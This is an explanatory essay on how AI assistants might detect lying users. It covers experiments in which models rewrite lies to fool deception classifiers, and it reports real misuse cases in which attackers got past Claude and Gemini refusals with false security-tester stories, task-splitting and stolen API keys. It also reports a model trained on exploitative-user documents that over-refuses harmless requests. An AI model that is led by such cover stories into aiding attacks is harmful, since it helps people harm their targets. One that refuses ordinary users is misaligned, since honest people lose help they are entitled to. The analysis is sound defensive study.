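Assistants do better with claims about well-documented subjects. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. General knowledge can also rule out some claims about events missing from a model's training data. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test with 240 false claims about events after a model's training data ended. The model rated 122 of them as refutable from general knowledge, such as a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. It had specific facts against only one. For 108, it reported no reliable basis for a verdict, and an assistant without such a basis should neither believe nor suspect the user.

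A user can also slip a false claim into a question. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing a detail in questions about the news, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong research group. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80% of the false details, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 78%, Grok 4 59% and GPT-5 36%. Each model was asked only 100 such questions, all in English. A lie detector must also accept true details, and the test doesn't show how often the models would have objected to those.

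An assistant can check a user's claim most reliably against a document it already has. In the main experiment by Suzgun and colleagues, models found the right source but misread it in only 49 of 12,600 answers. A retailer's assistant with access to a customer's order can compare the purchase date the customer gives with the date on the receipt, so it does not need to search for the right source or guess what is normal. An assistant that can open a user's files can check whether a contract contains the clause the user describes.

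Records can't always show whether a user is lying. The nursing register may not list the shop worker because she is not a nurse, but it may also not list a real nurse under her current name if she registered before she married. Many claims have no record to check. An order history shows when the headphones man bought his headphones, but not what the hinge looked like when he opened the box.

### From a false claim to a lie

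Even a perfect fact-check can show only that a claim is false, not that the user is lying. An assistant can find out in seconds that the tenant is wrong about the repainting law, but he believes what he said. The DEFABEL experiments showed that models tend to confuse falsehood with lying.

Suppose 50 of a retailer's 1,000 customers lie about when they bought a product so that the warranty will cover it, and 38 of the other 950 (4%) misremember the date. The order history shows that all 88 dates are wrong. If the assistant called all 88 customers liars, it would be wrong about 38 of them, or 43%. The records are accurate and the assistant has read them correctly, but they don't show what each customer believed.

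To show that someone lied, an assistant needs evidence of what they knew. People usually know what their job is and whether they sat on their headphones, so a false statement about either is more likely to be a lie than a false statement about the law. A motive also makes a lie more likely, though an honest customer with a broken product wants a refund just as much as a dishonest one. The best evidence would be an earlier message that shows what the person knew. For example, a customer who blames a defect for his broken headphones might have asked earlier how to glue a hinge he had sat on.

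Often the assistant doesn't need to decide whether a user is lying. It can tell a tenant what the law requires, or show a customer the date on the receipt and explain that the warranty has expired, without accusing either of them of lying.

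## Liars who adapt to the detector

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from liars who did not know how anyone would judge their words. A customer who broke his own headphones and lies about it to a retailer's AI assistant has a reason to find out. If he learns what the assistant looks for in a complaint, he can change his message accordingly, and the assistant's accuracy on earlier customers no longer predicts its accuracy on him.

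### Why knowing the rule helps a liar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) describes this as a game. One player publishes a classifier, and the other can then change their submission before it is classified. The second player makes a change only if being accepted is worth the effort or expense. For example, a school might admit children partly by how many books their parents own, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who hear of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The statistics behind the rule were correct, but they came from families who had no reason to buy books to get their children admitted.

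Cues to lying can fail in the same way. Suppose a detector checks only whether an account contains a complication, and that, as before, 60% of true accounts and 45% of false ones contain one. The table shows what happens when liars learn the rule and the detector's owner responds.

| Lies with a complication | What the detector treats as a lie | Truths believed | Lies caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
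| 45% (liars don't know the rule) | No complication | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| 100% | No complication | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 100% | A complication | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 60% | No complication | 60% | 40% | 50% |

In the second row, accuracy is far below chance because liars now look more honest than honest people do. The owner can reverse the rule, as in the third row, but then accuses 60% of honest users. Liars can also respond by leaving complications out. They do best if they include complications exactly as often as honest people, which removes the difference that either rule relies on. Email spammers likewise aim to make spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail, according to *"In vivo" spam filtering*. Liars can only guess how often honest people include complications, but a language model that has read many honest accounts might estimate this more accurately.

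### Rewriting aimed at one judge

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had language models rewrite lies to make them seem true. They used 505 personal stories, of which 243 described something that had happened to the writer in the past six months. The writers of the other 262 had read a short summary of someone else's experience and made up a story about it. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, and in a second study GPT-4o, rewrote the false stories, while the true ones stayed as they were. Separate raters found that GPT-4o's versions fitted the summaries as well as the liars' own versions.

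Some rewrites were meant to convince people, and others to convince a simple classifier that used word frequencies. In the second study, GPT-4o was also told how its target reached a judgement. The table gives the results for the simple classifier, a fine-tuned version of FLAN-T5, and people who rated how detailed each story was.

| Judge | Original lies | Lies rewritten for a different judge | Lies rewritten for this judge |
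|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Simple classifier (accuracy) | 64% | 63% to 65% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 (accuracy) | 78% | 71% to 77% | Not tested |

People and the simple classifier each fell to chance when lies were rewritten to fool them. When the rewriting was meant to fool a different target, the two classifiers still scored 63% to 77%. The abstract gives the top of this range as 78%, but that is FLAN-T5's score on the original lies. The simple classifier had caught 80% of the original lies but only 55% of those rewritten to fool it. It wrongly flagged 54% of the true stories in both cases, so after the rewriting it flagged liars and honest people about equally often.

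People's accuracy could fall less because it was already low before any rewriting. Their ratings of detail separated the original truths and lies with an effect size of 0.30, equivalent to 56% accuracy at the best threshold. People who judged directly whether an original statement was a lie performed at chance.

The study included no attack aimed at FLAN-T5, so it doesn't show that a more accurate classifier would resist one. GPT-4o also had only one attempt at each story and received no feedback on whether it had succeeded. A liar who can see the assistant's response has an advantage that this experiment did not measure.

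### Up to ten attempts with the verdict shown

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave attackers that advantage. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a fairly recent transformer, on the same collection of stories. On the 505 shortened test stories, it was 78% accurate, with an AUC of 0.86. It scored only 51% to 59% on four other collections, including hotel reviews and court transcripts, so it detected at best one kind of lie.

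Pfründer and colleagues picked 262 stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. The attackers were volunteers and Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. Each received one story and tried to reverse the verdict by rewriting it, making a lie pass as a truth or a truth as a lie. They had up to ten attempts, saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one, and stopped once the verdict changed. The researchers then excluded inattentive volunteers, Llama versions that were too short and human versions that strayed too far from the original. This left 501 rewriting sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

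| Attacker | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies | AUC after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 0.77 |

People could make a lie look true or a truth look false about half the time. Llama made nine in ten lies pass as true, and on average needed fewer than three attempts to reach its best version of a lie, but it could hardly make a truth look false. Its versions changed most of the measured features in the same direction, whichever goal it had. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that Llama had no usable representation of how lies differ from truths, and so made everything sound truthful.

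The classifier may also have come to associate machine-written prose with honesty. When Llama paraphrased the stories under instructions that didn't mention deception, 35.4% of the lies were classified as truths and 0.8% of the truths as lies. Some change was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen stories with extreme scores, which tend to become less extreme when a story is altered. But they chose the truths in the same way, and those hardly changed. The instruction to deceive mattered too, since 53.8% of the lies passed on the first attempt when Llama was told to fool the classifier. Testing other classifiers would show how much of the result was specific to ModernBERT.

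### How a detector can miss nine lies in ten and keep an AUC of 0.77

After Llama's rewriting, the classifier caught only 9% of the lies (a recall of 0.09), yet its AUC was still 0.77. Both are possible because AUC measures how well the classifier ranks lies above truths, regardless of the threshold that determines recall.

On average, Llama's best versions cut the classifier's confidence in its original verdict by about 59 percentage points for lies and 9 for truths. If the classifier first rated a lie 90% likely to be a lie and a truth 10% likely to be one, average changes would move those ratings to 31% and 19%. Both are below the classifier's 50% threshold, so it would classify both stories as true, but it would still rank the lie as more suspicious.

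A threshold of 25% would separate these two stories, but only until attackers adapted to it. They stopped rewriting a lie as soon as it fell below 50%, so with a threshold of 25% they would have kept rewriting until it fell below 25%.

The attacks also lowered the AUC by more than the drop from 0.86 to 0.77 suggests. The 0.86 covers all 505 test stories, but the attackers worked only on stories that the classifier had judged correctly and with confidence. It had rated each of those lies at least 80% likely to be a lie and each of those truths at most 20% likely, so its AUC on them started at exactly 1.

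On the other hand, rewriting the truths made the classifier look worse than it would with ordinary users, since honest people don't try to sound like liars. The volunteers' AUC of 0.59 would have been higher if they had rewritten only the lies, instead of also disguising half of the truths as lies. So neither AUC measures how well the classifier would separate adaptive liars from honest users. The share of lies that passed is more useful because it doesn't depend on what happened to the truths, but it covers only lies that the classifier had confidently caught before they were rewritten. In the full test, the classifier had missed 17% of the lies before anyone rewrote them.

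### Retraining against new lies

The obvious response is to retrain the detector on the lies that fooled it. Developers of email filters have done this many times. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), spammers began in 2005 to put their messages in images, which text filters could not read. When filters began to analyse images, spammers added random noise to them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes this cycle of attack and retraining as endless. It argues that designers can slow the cycle by anticipating attacks, because attackers then need more time and skill to find new weaknesses.

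A detector that is updated as liars adapt should be compared with a fixed rule that liars have also adapted to. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019), a theoretical study of repeated contests with spammers, does this with "Stackelberg regret", which is the detector's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single fixed rule if spammers had adapted to that rule. Using the fixed rule's score on spammers who had not adapted to it would make the rule look too good.

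*Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) simulated a contest between a fake-review spammer and a detector on three sets of reviews. The spammer could mix several strategies, and the detector combined several existing detection methods with adjustable weights. After each round, the spammer shifted towards the strategies that had worked, and the detector changed its weights to limit the damage. A spammer who knew how a fixed detector worked could always get some fakes past it. The detector trained against changing strategies performed better, even against the most damaging mixture the spammer could use.

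Dou and colleagues measured damage by the effect on a business's revenue, because a detector can catch most fake reviews and still miss the few from trusted accounts that influence customers most. A retailer might likewise catch many small false claims and miss the expensive ones. However, the simulated spammers could only combine strategies the researchers gave them, while a real liar may invent a new one.

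Kleinberg and colleagues propose similar training for lie detectors, but neither rewriting study tested it. The training would require examples of lies that had succeeded, but a retailer that believes a false claim usually pays it and never learns it was false. The retailer could find some of these lies by having an engineer inspect a random sample of returned products, including those from customers the detector classified as truthful.

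A retrained detector might also learn to recognise rewriting instead of lying. Pfründer and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell original stories from rewritten ones about 80% of the time. If a company trained its detector on AI-rewritten lies and unedited truths, the detector could score well just by flagging AI-written text. It might not flag such text reliably, because *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), a paper on fake product reviews, cites research suggesting that AI-text detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

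### Hiding verdicts and limiting attempts

The owner of a detector can also make it harder for liars to learn what works. Keeping the method secret should help somewhat, since Kleinberg and colleagues found that rewriting a statement to fool one judge did little to fool another. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile defence because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules from its decisions. An assistant has particular trouble hiding its decisions, because the shop worker can see whether it has given her the dose. A retailer could receive every claim without comment and send its decision the next day, which would slow the headphones man down but also make honest customers wait.

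Llama's first attempts give some idea of what limiting the number of attempts could achieve. Llama had been told how the classifier scored the original story but had no feedback on its own writing, and 53.8% of the lies passed. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, 90.6% passed. Allowing only one attempt would therefore have stopped a little under half of the lies. Extra attempts always came with extra feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped more. Neither study compared a detector that hid its verdicts with one that showed them, or compared different limits on attempts.

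Limits also depend on recognising returning users. The shop worker can open a second account, and so can people who give deployed assistants false cover stories. An honest customer whose first message was unclear loses the chance to explain it.

### Evidence that is costly to fake

Another approach is to base the verdict on things that a liar can't easily change. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the posts were spam. The researchers rated how difficult or self-defeating it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. A spammer can easily change the number of words, but removing the web address that the spam is meant to advertise defeats its purpose. A classifier that used these ratings did better than a standard one even when spammers could change their posts only slightly. The posts were real, but the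 researchers simulated the spammers' changes and chose the ratings themselves. The advantage remained when they deliberately gave the classifier inaccurate ratings.

*What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the wording of reviews or the behaviour of the accounts that posted them better predicted which reviews the website Yelp had filtered out. Behaviour predicted this very well, and wording did so less well. The labels came from Yelp's own filter, which weakens the evidence. If the filter relies mainly on behaviour, behaviour will predict its decisions whether or not they are right.

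Verifiable detail is the best-tested evidence of this kind for lies told by people. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it still separated liars from truth-tellers after both had learned how the method worked. The method should also work when AI rewrites a lie, since someone can still check the details however well they are worded.

### Honest users who polish their messages

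Many honest people also use AI to correct their grammar or make a message clearer. If liars and honest users both send text that a model has rewritten, some differences between their messages may disappear even though nobody is trying to fool a detector. Llama's plain paraphrases suggest how this could happen. They rarely made a true story look false, but more than a third of the paraphrased lies went undetected.

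*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. It found that employers were willing to pay much more for workers with customised applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. In a simulation where written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

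*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million applications on the same site from before and after it introduced a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who wrote their own lost some of the benefit too. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, which may favour established workers over newcomers. These letters were signs of effort and ability, not lies, but a careful account of a broken product could lose its value as evidence in the same way.

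AI assistance can make people harder or easier to tell apart. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT. Overall, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4% to 9%, and evaluators asked for costlier evidence, such as background checks, 6% to 9% more often. But evaluators became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than those of non-experts. No one has tested this with lies, but something similar could happen with an honest traveller who struggles to describe the theft of her suitcase in English. AI could help her report what she remembers, while a liar would still have to invent a story.

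A company that treats AI-written text as a warning sign could wrongly suspect honest writers who used AI only for small edits. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a study of programs that try to recognise AI-written text, reports that one program, GLTR, flagged 7% of texts written entirely by people, but 41% after GPT-4o had made extremely minor edits. After similarly small edits by an older Llama model, three commercial programs flagged between 32% and 65%.

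Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor lie detector. Suppose all 50 liars among a retailer's 1,000 customers have a model write their complaints, and so do 300 of the 950 honest customers. If the retailer treated every AI-written complaint as a lie, it would catch all 50 liars, but 300 of its 350 accusations (86%) would be false.

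## Lying users in deployed assistants

Researchers in a laboratory study know which statements are lies, but companies that run AI assistants seldom do, and their published reports mostly cover the liars they caught. These reports still show that, in practice, something other than the wording usually exposes a false story.

### Attackers who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used Claude Code, a version of its model Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

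Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the attackers lied. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive testing. The story was plausible because companies do pay such firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The attackers' software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that lacked the wider context. Claude accepted the story and carried out the tasks.

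Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Anthropic does not say whether the first alert came from one account or several, but its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The evidence was a pattern of activity over time, and Anthropic does not mention any inconsistency in the attackers' story.

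A single request to scan a server can look the same whether it comes from a genuine tester or a spy. Thousands of requests aimed at 30 organisations in several countries provide more evidence of spying, although a large security firm using automated tools might also look unusual. The surest way to check the story would have been to ask the targets whether they had hired anyone to test their systems.

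Even a list of everything the espionage group asked for would not have distinguished it from other banned accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100. It had used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and a few low-risk accounts had used more. The group differed from them in linking its techniques into one largely automatic operation.

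### What exposed other false stories

In November 2025, Google described a similar lie told to its model Gemini. An attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave information that could help with an attack. The attacker kept using this story for several weeks. The first request should have made the second more suspicious, but Gemini apparently gave more weight to the new explanation.

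The February issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on misuse, describes a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool. Google writes that such activity triggered Gemini's safety responses, and that the company took broader action because of the groups' "operational security failures", meaning mistakes in hiding who they were. The May issue describes another group that made up a research project about weaknesses in internet routers. Google does not report that Gemini recognised the story as false in either case.

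Evidence from outside the chat often matters more than the chat itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the account owners had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel.

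Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One user claimed to represent an equipment manufacturer in the US defence industry while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes the user was linked to a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply China's navy, and found the case during its own investigations into weapons development. Another user, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, produced propaganda that looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic first identified the network involved after a tip from outside investigators.

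Several of these users hid their purpose by splitting up the work. An Iranian user spread the development of spying software across 16 accounts set up as separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses by asking for price quotes, suppliers and tender documents. Anthropic writes that such cases are hard to identify because each request seems mundane. The buyer could have been truthful in every request and still concealed the purpose.

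Some harmful users do not lie to the assistant. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fabricated American and Chinese-immigrant personas on social media. The same accounts asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they kept the operation hidden. They deceived the people who read their posts but were candid with ChatGPT, so even a perfect detector of lying users would not have flagged them.

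An honest user may not know that their work is harmful. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme whose thousands of researchers mostly thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had sincerely described this work to an assistant and received help, the assistant would still have contributed to a weapon.

### The liars nobody counted

None of these reports gives the share of lying users that a company catches. A company could calculate that share only if it knew how many it missed, and an undetected lie looks like any other message. The 832 accounts could be most of the attackers who used Claude that year or a small fraction of them.

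The accounts are not a random sample of attackers either. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The 2026 cases are even less representative, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

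Companies also see only part of what a liar does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that some groups use different AI models for different stages of their work. Someone who tells one assistant a false story and takes the answer to another may not give either company enough evidence to suspect them.

A company could estimate how many liars it misses as the airport trial did, by paying testers to use its assistant under false identities and counting how many it catches. The company would know that these testers were lying, which it can't be sure of in real cases. The estimate would cover only the kinds of lies the testers thought of, and testers who stop short of causing real damage may leave fewer traces than attackers do.

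### Guessing whether a user is an adult

OpenAI checks ordinary users for one kind of false claim. Some teenagers tell ChatGPT that they are adults, and since January 2026 the company has used a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Accounts the model classifies as under 18 get a version of ChatGPT with extra protections.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses a user's stated age as one piece of evidence, along with how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is usually active and how usage changes over time. A fifteen-year-old can type a false date of birth in seconds, but would find it harder to acquire an account several years old or to chat during school hours every week.

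An age prediction that contradicts a user's stated age does not prove that anyone lied. For example, a father may have created an account with his real age and let his daughter use it. OpenAI only has to choose which version of ChatGPT to provide, so it doesn't have to determine whether anyone lied.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system wrongly placed some adults in the teen version, and that they objected to having to supply more personal details to get out of it. The complaints don't show how often this happens, but even a low error rate would affect many people. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of 100 million adults, five million would be in the teen version.

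A misclassified adult can appeal through the account settings. Persona, an outside identity-verification company, checks a selfie or, in some cases, an official ID. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the image within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. Users can also verify in advance if the option is available.

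Appeals correct only one of the two kinds of error, because adults placed in the teen version have a reason to complain and teenagers placed in the adult version usually don't. If OpenAI judged the model by its appeals, it would learn about many of the adults it had wrongly flagged but almost none of the minors it had missed. Lowering the threshold for treating someone as a minor would catch more teenagers but also send more adults to Persona. In its announcement, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI called the approach "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile.

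### One response for everyone who might ask

Assistants have no such detector for most claims. An assistant that reads "I'm a nurse" must respond without knowing whether it is true. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in this version in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and why. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that setting and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, the constitution treats this as a choice of policy.

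OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidance on how its models should behave, uses similar reasoning for requests that might serve an illegal purpose. Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should generally not assume bad intentions when the context is unclear, unless the help could cause severe harm and few of the people asking would have a legitimate use for it.

The method can be written as a sum for each possible response:

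value = (people who would use it well × average benefit) − (people who would misuse it × average added harm)

Added harm is only the harm a response makes possible beyond what people could easily do anyway. For example, repeating the safe dose of a drug adds little harm if the dose is printed on the packet.

Suppose a shop worker tells a public assistant that she is a nurse and asks how much of a sedative a patient can safely take, and that of 1,000 people who send this message, 20 would misuse a detailed answer. The assistant could give full clinical details, including how doses change for different patients. It could instead give a limited answer, with the published dose range, the warning signs of an overdose and advice to follow the prescription, or it could refuse.

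Suppose the full answer is worth 10 points to each person who uses it well and does 200 points of added harm for each person who misuses it. The limited answer is worth 8 points and does 10 points of harm. A refusal scores zero. The full answer then scores 980 × 10 − 20 × 200 = 5,800, and the limited answer scores 980 × 8 − 20 × 10 = 7,640. The table compares this group with two others, using the same points.

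| 1,000 people who ask | Would misuse the answer | Full answer | Limited answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a public assistant | 20 | 5,800 | 7,640 | 0 |
| Users of a hospital system that admits only checked staff | 1 | 9,790 | 7,982 | 0 |
| Public users who add that the patient must not notice | 600 | −116,000 | −2,800 | 0 |

The best response is different for each group. On the public assistant, the shop worker gets the limited answer, and so does a real nurse who sends the same words. The assistant bases this answer on an estimate of how many people in the whole group would cause harm, not on a judgment that either of them is lying. That estimate is much easier to get roughly right than a judgment of one stranger's honesty.

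The split between the groups also depends on what people would do with the answer, not on whether they told the truth. A novelist who pretends to be a nurse to get a scene right belongs with the 980, while the 20 would include a real nurse who describes herself truthfully but plans to hurt a patient.

A stated profession can still affect the answer, since it may change who is likely to be asking. But anyone can claim a profession, and more people would lie about theirs if doing so reliably got them the full answer. With these figures, the full answer is better than the limited one only if 10 or fewer of the 1,000 would misuse it, so a few extra liars could make the limited answer better.

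The points are invented, and in practice an assistant has to guess them. Its guesses about rare misuse matter most when the possible harm is very large. If one misuse could do a million points of harm, a single such person among the 1,000 would outweigh any benefit in the table. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats some requests as too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a million would do harm, and others as worth answering even if most senders intend harm, because they could do little.

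Honest people are also worse off. In the example, each of the 980 loses 2 points compared with the full answer because 20 others are lying. A more cautious assistant would refuse all 980, who would then lose far more.

Under the constitution, if someone gives false context to get Claude's help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to that person, and Claude has acted reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of what it was told. That may be fair to the assistant, but it does not help the victims, which is a reason for developers not to rely on the model's judgement alone.

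The espionage case shows another weakness in the method. Most people who ask for help scanning a server have a legitimate reason, so a rule for that one message would favour helping. But the attackers sent a long series of such messages, which hardly any honest user would do. The method would have to be applied to everything an account has done. The copies of Claude working on separate tasks could not do this, but Anthropic's monitoring systems could, and they eventually caught the group.

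### Checking users outside the conversation

The hospital system in the table can give fuller answers because someone checked its users beforehand. A business that builds a product on Claude can likewise tell it to trust what users say about their occupation. The business is then responsible for checking that these claims are true, and it can't replace that check with a quiz that the assistant writes and grades.

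Developers have begun to vet users for security work, where attackers and defenders need much of the same help. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, on its most capable models. For riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence, it runs a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved defenders keep using the models for their work. Such programmes are often called trusted access.

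Approval applies to an account, but someone other than the approved holder may be using it. Anthropic found one account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Checking the account holder would have revealed nothing about the person typing, and the account's pattern of use combined the activity of all these customers.

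An attacker can also pose as a legitimate customer with a stolen API key, a kind of password that software uses to connect to a model and that identifies the paying customer. One activist hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations, so its traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. If an owner had passed a security check, the hacker would have benefited from it.

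This trade is large enough that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre mentioned it on 24 November 2026, when it warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models are a separate problem for verification, because a person can run one on their own computer without telling anyone who they are.

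Identity checks can fail too. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated had software that automatically opened accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces and passed their identity checks. The group also lured people to look-alike websites, where they completed a genuine identity check with their own documents while the group captured the verified session and gained access. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

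A real professional record does not prove good intentions either. Another attacker broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. A programme that admitted people with a history of such rewards might have let this person in.

Users banned for abusing their access often return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including for work on making a virus more transmissible. The operators were back within days, and within weeks they were using ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities. They also modified the platform to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Google describes publicly available software that registers accounts in bulk and bypasses text-message verification,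 which makes banned accounts easy to replace.

Stronger checks would make these tricks harder, but they require more information about every user. A company that verifies security researchers may need to know who employs them and what they are working on. Detecting patterns across conversations requires storing and analysing what people write, but some customers pay for services that store nothing. The platform for researchers used one of these services to hide the content of its requests. Honest customers, such as a hospital protecting patients' records or a law firm protecting clients' records, might also choose the service because it stores nothing.

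Verification also excludes people whose claims are true but hard to document. A self-taught researcher who looks for security flaws in her spare time has no employer to vouch for her, and a small charity that needs to test its own website may have nobody who can complete an application. They can still use the assistant, but they get only the answers it gives the general public. Those answers become less useful to them if the developer relies on verification to justify making the assistant more cautious with unverified users.

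## What happens when a model is made more suspicious

A developer can make an assistant more suspicious by changing its instructions, its training or the score at which a detector flags a possible lie. Any of these changes can catch more liars. But unless the assistant also gets better at telling liars from honest users, it will suspect more honest users too, who usually far outnumber liars.

### Catching more liars by suspecting more people

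Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them lie. A detector that correctly classifies 74.4% of each group, the average accuracy of trained classifiers, catches 74 liars. It also flags 2,534 of the 9,900 honest users, so 97% of the people it flags are honest. At 54.6%, the accuracy of general-purpose models prompted with theories of deception, 98.8% of the people flagged are honest, compared with 99% if users were picked at random.

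Now suppose the developer lowers the better detector's threshold so that it catches 90 of the 100 liars. Under the bell-curve model, its d′ stays at 1.31, but it now flags almost half of the honest users.

| Detector | Liars flagged (of 100) | Honest users flagged (of 9,900) | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% accurate on both groups | 74 | 2,534 | 97.1% |
| The same detector with a lower threshold | 90 | 4,833 | 98.2% |
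| 54.6% accurate on both groups | 55 | 4,495 | 98.8% |

The lower threshold catches 16 more liars and flags 2,299 more honest users, almost 150 for each extra liar.

For half of its flags to be right, a detector that catches 74 liars can flag only 74 honest users. Its specificity, the share of honest users it doesn't flag, would have to be 99.25%. A detector that catches 55 liars would need 99.45%. If the threshold of the 74.4% detector were raised until half its flags were right, it would catch only about one liar in 200. The bell-curve model is unreliable at such extremes, but a company clearly can't solve the problem by adjusting the threshold alone.

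### A model trained to expect bad users

Reports on misuse, such as those AI companies publish, may end up in the training data of later models. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether training a model on documents about bad users makes it suspicious of ordinary ones. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on 12,358 invented news articles, research papers and similar documents, in which people mostly used AI assistants to exploit others. They trained other copies on matching documents in which people had better motives for the same tasks. In one set, for example, researchers had an assistant survey their field either to mislead funders or to make findings accessible.

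Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 tasks from a benchmark that Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OpenSafeIntent*. Each task has three versions, one with a harmless purpose, one with an ambiguous purpose and one with an openly malicious purpose. The models judged the user's intent and separately chose whether to help fully (scored 1), help within limits (0.6), ask for clarification (0.3) or refuse (0).

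| Measure | Model trained on exploitative users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests judged to have bad intent | 78% | At most 2% (all other models) |
| Ambiguous requests judged to have bad intent | 99% | At most 23% (all other models) |
| Average help with harmless requests | 0.79 | 0.87 (original model) |
| Average help with malicious requests | 0.27 | 0.03 (original model) |

The suspicious model helped harmless users somewhat less and malicious users much more. Its suspicion did not make it careful, probably because the training changed more than its view of users. It also scored highest on tests of traits such as Machiavellianism and lowest on a test of alignment. Different training might produce an equally suspicious model that refuses malicious requests.

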